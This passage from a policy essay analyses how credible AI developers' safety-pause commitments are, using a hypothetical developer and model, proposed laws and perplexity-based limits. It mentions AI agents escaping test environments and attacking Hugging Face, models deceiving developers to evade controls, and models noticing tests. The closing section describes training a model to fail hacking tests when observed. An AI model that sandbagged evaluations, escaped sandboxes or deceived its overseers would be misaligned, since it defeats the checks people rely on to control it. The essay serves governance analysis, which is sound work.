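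Investors' claims can be far larger than the fines under SB 53. Tech Trenches puts Anthropic's offering at $81 billion. If a false statement cost investors a tenth of that, their claim could come to about $8 billion, some 8,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences until it had to do so under this kind of liability.

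If Anthropic had invented the pretraining delay it disclosed in its prospectus, investors might have grounds to sue. This legal risk makes a statement about a past pause more believable.

But the same liability encourages a company to promise very little about the future. Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It warned that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Because it disclosed both risks, it would be in a fairly strong legal position whether it paused too long or not long enough.

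Anthropic told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will correctly identify capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In an earlier draft, Anthropic called its models' possible awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. It also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, a schedule that is hard to combine with a long pause.

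Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the final text that Anthropic will bring in evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. Yet that text also disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen alone. The company had done more than it would promise investors, much as it keeps its more ambitious safety goals out of its compliance framework.

After a listing, investors who sue over an essay or interview generally have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. The company also gets some protection for forecasts made with proper warnings. Amodei's statement of 30 November that pretraining would wait until January falls under these weaker rules. The statement could be fraudulent if Anthropic had already started the run, but investors would have much less basis for a claim if the company honestly changed its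 mind in December.

Securities law also protects people who trade the shares, and their interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose Marlow announces a pause, secretly keeps training Heron and ends up with a much better product. If the share price rose when the truth came out, shareholders who bought during the supposed pause would have no loss to sue over. The people the pause was meant to protect would have no claim under securities law.

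Even so, liability may already have affected one ruling. Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met five days after METR publicly questioned its earlier ruling. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and leaving out a material fact could have been very expensive. But it had been preparing its own analysis and might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

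## Which design features make a commitment credible

Marlow's reputation gives it a reason to honour a pause of up to 3.6 months, but its security engineers need eight months. A better-designed commitment could close that gap by shortening the pause, making each month less expensive, or making a breach more likely to be discovered and more damaging to Marlow when it is. It also has to stop Marlow from avoiding the pause by ruling that Heron is below the threshold.

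### Triggers, early warnings and defaults

When outsiders can measure a trigger, Marlow has little left to decide about whether it has been met. Unfortunately, the quantities that are easiest to check are poor guides to danger. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a law that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An auditor could check all of these figures, but a model just past 10²⁵ operations may be harmless. Anthropic wants to replace the computing test with capability thresholds eventually, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

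Events can also be triggers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make developers report certain incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody was harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists three: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, or the developer loses control of a model. The article interprets the last as covering any escape from a test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' early-July escapes several days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. But test environments leak often, so officials could receive many trivial reports, and a developer that wants to avoid reporting might look less hard for leaks.

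An early-warning line with a buffer shortens the pause. Suppose Marlow starts building its safeguards five months before Heron reaches the threshold. When the pause begins, only three months of work remain, which is within the 3.6 months that Marlow's reputation can support. If time horizons double every four months, a developer that considers a 40-hour horizon dangerous should start work at about 17 hours to be five months early. OpenAI prepared its July 2025 biology safeguards from a forecast, which is evidence that this can work. The drawback is that Marlow may spend months on safeguards for an ability that arrives late or never.

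A default of treating a threshold as crossed whenever tests cannot rule it out keeps Marlow from benefiting from weak tests, but it can also require safeguards on many harmless models. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have crossed a threshold, and the tests clear half of the other 90 and none of the dangerous ones. Marlow would add safeguards to 55 models, 45 of them unnecessarily. Anthropic accepted that risk with Claude Opus 4, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, when the safeguards were ready and the releases could go ahead. A developer with no safeguards ready will find the default much harder to accept, which is another reason to have an early-warning line.

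A commitment that sets a deadline should also say what happens if the deadline is missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release but gives it no power to block them. If CAISI doesn't finish in time, the developer can release the model anyway. A developer that expected a bad result could therefore delay the evaluation by answering CAISI's questions slowly. Pausing the deadline whenever the developer owes information would remove that advantage, though a slow agency could still delay a harmless model.

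### Who interprets the words, and who can change them

A commitment is more credible when it is interpreted by an independent party that loses nothing from a pause. Rogoff made a similar case for delegating monetary policy to a conservative central banker. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier with access to all their operations and records. The verifier would judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate and send its findings to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate a softer version before the government saw it.

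But each developer would choose its own verifier. If there were five to choose from, each with an independent 30% chance of being lenient, the chance that at least one was lenient would be 83%. Under the bill, a congressional watchdog would also report every year on whether the auditors remain independent, but its report might come too late for any particular model.

Better evidence about appointing auditors comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited them. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* that these auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and that the factories then polluted less. Pollution readings are easier to recheck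 than a model's capabilities, but AI auditors would also be tempted to please whoever hires them.

Delegation can go too far, as in Rogoff's model. An interpreter whose only duty was to prevent harm might never approve a release. The interpreter should also have to consider the downsides of a delay, and publish its reasons.

A developer that can freely rewrite its rules has little need to reinterpret them, so a commitment is more credible if changes take effect only after a delay. Kydland and Prescott proposed two years. That is too long for AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold while developers waited to correct a bad rule. A 90-day delay would be more workable. Anthropic narrowed part of its novel-weapons threshold 14 days before it published its ruling on Claude Mythos 5. Under a 90-day delay, it would have had to apply the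 old wording and decide whether the model substantially sped up the work of a state weapons programme.

A developer could wait out the notice period by prolonging its tests, so the old text should also govern any model already being tested. Stricter rules could take effect at once. Many amendments tighten some rules and loosen others, so an independent interpreter should decide whether each one counts as stricter or looser. LawAI, a legal research organisation, advises keeping a law's coverage up to date by stating the law's purpose, reviewing it periodically and naming a capable body to update it. This advice would help here too. If a framework states its purpose, the interpreter can check whether new wording still serves it.

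### Exceptions, penalties and rivals

An escape clause with a price corresponds to the override in Lohmann's model. Suppose a pause costs Marlow $200 million a month in normal times and $400 million a month once a rival launches a competing product. If Marlow had to pay $300 million for each month of pause it skipped, it would pause in normal times and use the clause after the launch.

A penalty for using the clause isn't enough on its own. In Lohmann's model, the government overrides its central banker after an extreme shock, when society as a whole would benefit, but Marlow would use the clause whenever it stood to lose a lot of money, which could be when Heron was most dangerous. The clause therefore also needs conditions that someone else can verify and terms for restoring the safeguards, as the gold standard had. The main argument for letting the interpreter add conditions is that those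 written in advance will miss some real emergencies.

A penalty for breach applies Walsh's contract to a company. To make an eight-month pause worth honouring, Marlow would need to face a penalty of about $1.2 billion, on top of the damage to its reputation, if outsiders had an 80% chance of discovering a breach. If an independent interpreter made discovery certain, about $780 million would be enough. The penalty must apply to breaking the promise or hiding evidence, because a charge for crossing the threshold would reward weak tests. A smaller charge for breaches that a company reports and corrects promptly would encourage honesty. If a reported breach cost $200 million and a concealed one $800 million, and Marlow cared only about those charges, it would report whenever the chance of discovery was above 25%. Large penalties also discourage companies from promising anything, as the split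 between voluntary and legal frameworks suggests.

Reciprocity reduces what a pause costs. If Marlow's rivals stopped too and its losses fell to $50 million a month, its reputation alone would support a pause of more than 14 months. No fine in current law has nearly as large an effect. But a secret breach becomes more tempting when everyone else has stopped, so reciprocity depends on inspection. Rivals that agree to hold back products can also look like a cartel. In September Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

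### Perplexity as a shared trigger

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that all developers could share. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross these limits until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

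Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N]

Suppose Heron reads "The cat sat" as three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4, so Heron is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the average, called log-perplexity. The perplexities in this table are based on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

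| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

Perplexity has stayed informative from GPT-3.5 onwards, while ordinary tests saturate. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, prefers it to computing power as a basis for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. But Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers can therefore use perplexity to decide when to look for new dangers but not to predict which ones they will find, so it works better as an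 early-warning line than as a capability threshold.

Scores are hard to compare because perplexity depends on a model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text. Heron gave "The cat sat" a probability of 1/64, so it would score 6 bits over 11 bytes, or 0.55, however many tokens the phrase contained. Microsoft has already reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model. This can be compared with OpenAI's figures because OpenAI shared its test text and the two companies use the same tokeniser, which Suleyman calls a special case.

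A developer close to a limit on perplexity would also have an incentive to make its model look worse at prediction than it is, the reverse of the usual incentive to cheat. Marlow, for example, could switch to a tokeniser that cut the same text into 5% fewer pieces, which would raise a log-perplexity from 0.80 to 0.84 without changing Heron's predictions. That increase is as large as the gap between 0.80 and 0.76, the log-perplexity at which OpenAI's model began solving open problems.

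Marlow could also exploit the choice of test text. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If the shared test were also code, Marlow could leave most code out of pretraining, record a poor score and teach Heron to program afterwards. A neutral body could keep a varied test text secret, but it would also need to know what Marlow did after the test.

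The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that it misses gains from later training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from reasoning and other training after the stage that perplexity measures. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might not have stopped any of it. Mowshowitz still wants every developer to publish its scores, because changes within one family of models are informative even if comparisons between companies are not. He also relays Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape could be an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

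### The November proposals compared

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki didn't propose a value or starting date for the first limit. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) cites a Reuters report that he also left open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it. His essay is therefore an invitation to negotiate a commitment, and it would be unfair to criticise it as a finished one.

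Eight days later, in an OpenAI post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for safeguards at successive capability thresholds and for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned with human aims. Such limits go further than existing frameworks, because good safeguards alone would not let a developer exceed them. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

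Stanciuc reports that Altman had earlier said no company should let its safety depend on what rivals do. Companies can follow that principle and still agree on shared limits if each keeps its own minimum and uses the agreement only to go further. OpenAI's current competitor clause doesn't fit the principle well, because it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker.

Amodei's five principles, published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, are an outline for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

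- Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, in a system modelled on bank supervision.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
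- Regulators could block models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds.

| | Pachocki | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Perplexity and other measurements, no values | Perplexity and other evaluations, no values | Capability thresholds set by an agency, no values |
| Interpreter | Not specified | Not specified; they expect "some degree of judgment" | Agency or licensed testers |
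| What stops a developer | Its promise | Shared industry standards | An official order |
| Rivals | Would accept common limits | Would follow shared standards | The law would bind every frontier company |

Amodei's outline has the most features that make a promise credible: an outside interpreter, a power to stop, and rules that bind rivals. But it leaves the thresholds to an agency that doesn't yet have that job, and its waiting period depends on what counts as "much more capable" and what counts as safety work. If a new model doubled the pace of research, a 90-day wait would set a company back 90 days, compared with about nine if the model added only 10%. The rule would therefore constrain developers most when AI was accelerating fastest.

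Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, which falls short of the proposal. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI argues that Anthropic has lobbied for minimal oversight, whatever the essays propose. Diario TI also reports that a draft bill from Anthropic that emerged in October would have overridden state laws, while Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He may have changed his mind, but legislators should give more weight to the bills Anthropic supports than to his essays.

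Some critics think the principles are too weak. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined developer couldn't easily game. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would remove the question of which safeguards are sufficient, but someone would still have to decide when a model was too powerful.

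### The case for flexibility

Stricter commitments are better only if the threshold is roughly in the right place. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that risk management as rigorous as that of older industries could take decades to develop for AI. He wants companies to publish rough commitments early, try them out and revise them. On this view, critics should ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions, instead of complaining about a lack of rigour. A 90-day delay and an outside interpreter could then preserve the mistakes of a first draft. The Bank of England's short-lived 7% threshold is evidence for his view.

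In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms, partly because governments might regulate badly. If AI research crossed a dangerous threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing models. They also warn against creating a regulator that people could easily misuse. An official with the power to block any model could favour one company or punish another.

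Governments can also use their discretion to stop development. According to ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases of frontier models based on criteria it has not specified. If that is right, developers can't prepare safeguards to meet the criteria because they don't know what they are. A published threshold would protect developers as well as the public.

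A mistaken pause also damages trust. Suppose Marlow stops work on Heron for four months because the model broke into a series of programs, then discovers that the solutions were in the model's training data. Marlow's engineers and investors will be harder to persuade next time, even if the next alarm is real. A framework can limit this damage by requiring only extra safeguards when the evidence is weak, and by letting the interpreter end a pause as soon as the reason for it no longer holds.

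### A vague promise rewritten

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) offers a simple example of a commitment: if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure there are "no easy ways" for consumers to get that help from it. This explains the idea well, but a developer could argue for months about what "easy" means. Marlow's invented promise about hacking is vaguer still:

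*If a model could significantly assist serious cyberattacks, Marlow will apply appropriate safeguards and pause if necessary.*

A stricter version, also with invented figures, could have these terms:

1. Before release or wide internal use, and every three months after that, a laboratory that a trustee picks by lot tests the model with Marlow's best agent software. The test uses 20 software flaws that became public after the training data ended.
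2. The threshold is a true success rate of 50%. The model counts as having crossed unless the test rules this out with 95% confidence.
3. If a model exploits three flaws, Marlow starts building the safeguards listed in an annex.
4. Once a model crosses, Marlow will not train it further, let it use tools or release it until the safeguards pass an outside test.
5. A panel that Marlow funds through the trustee and cannot dismiss settles disputes about wording, publishes its reasons and can end a mistaken pause.
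6. An amendment that loosens these terms takes effect after 90 days and never applies to a model whose training has begun.
7. Marlow may suspend term 4 only if the panel finds that a rival has released a model past the threshold with weaker safeguards. It pays $300 million a month into a fund for repairing public software, and the suspension ends after 60 days unless the panel renews it.
8. Marlow deposits $800 million with the trustee. It forfeits everything for a breach, or a quarter if it reports and corrects the breach within 72 hours.
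9. Any rival may sign the same terms. If all those on a published list do so, term 7 lapses.

Term 2 creates a buffer that depends on the quality of the test. If the flaws are independent, a model with a true success rate of 50% would exploit five or fewer of the 20 flaws about 2% of the time, and six or fewer about 6% of the time. Heron is therefore cleared by a score of five but not six. With 100 flaws, a score of 41 would clear it, so Marlow has a reason to pay for a longer test.

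If the outside test makes discovery certain, the deposit and Marlow's reputation together support a pause costing up to $1.62 billion, just above the $1.6 billion cost of pausing for eight months at $200 million a month.

### How Marlow could still evade it

Marlow could train Heron to fail at hacking whenever a task looked like a test, then remove that behavior after the laboratory finished testing. The laboratory could fine-tune Heron to look for hidden ability but might not find any, and Marlow would know much more than the laboratory about how the ability was hidden.

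Marlow could also exploit the timing of the tests. The terms cover its best agent software on the day of the test, so it could finish a much better version the following week and use it for almost three months before the next test. Or it could license Heron's weights to a joint venture that had signed nothing and let its partner continue the training. The panel might call that a breach if it found out about the deal.

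The 90-day notice period only hinders a company that doesn't plan ahead. Marlow knows its training schedule long before outsiders do, so it could publish a weaker threshold 91 days before it started training Heron's successor. Critics would have three months to object, but if they didn't change Marlow's mind, it could train the model under the weaker threshold without breaking its own rules.

Marlow could also choose to forfeit its deposit. If a rival's launch raised the cost of a pause to $400 million a month, losing the deposit and its reputation would cost Marlow more than pausing only if the pause lasted less than about four months. Starting the safeguards early should leave just three months of work at the threshold, so Marlow would still have reason to keep its promise. But term 3 requires Marlow only to start. If it assigned two engineers, it could reach the threshold with most of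 the eight months' work left, and forfeiting the deposit would then be cheaper than pausing.
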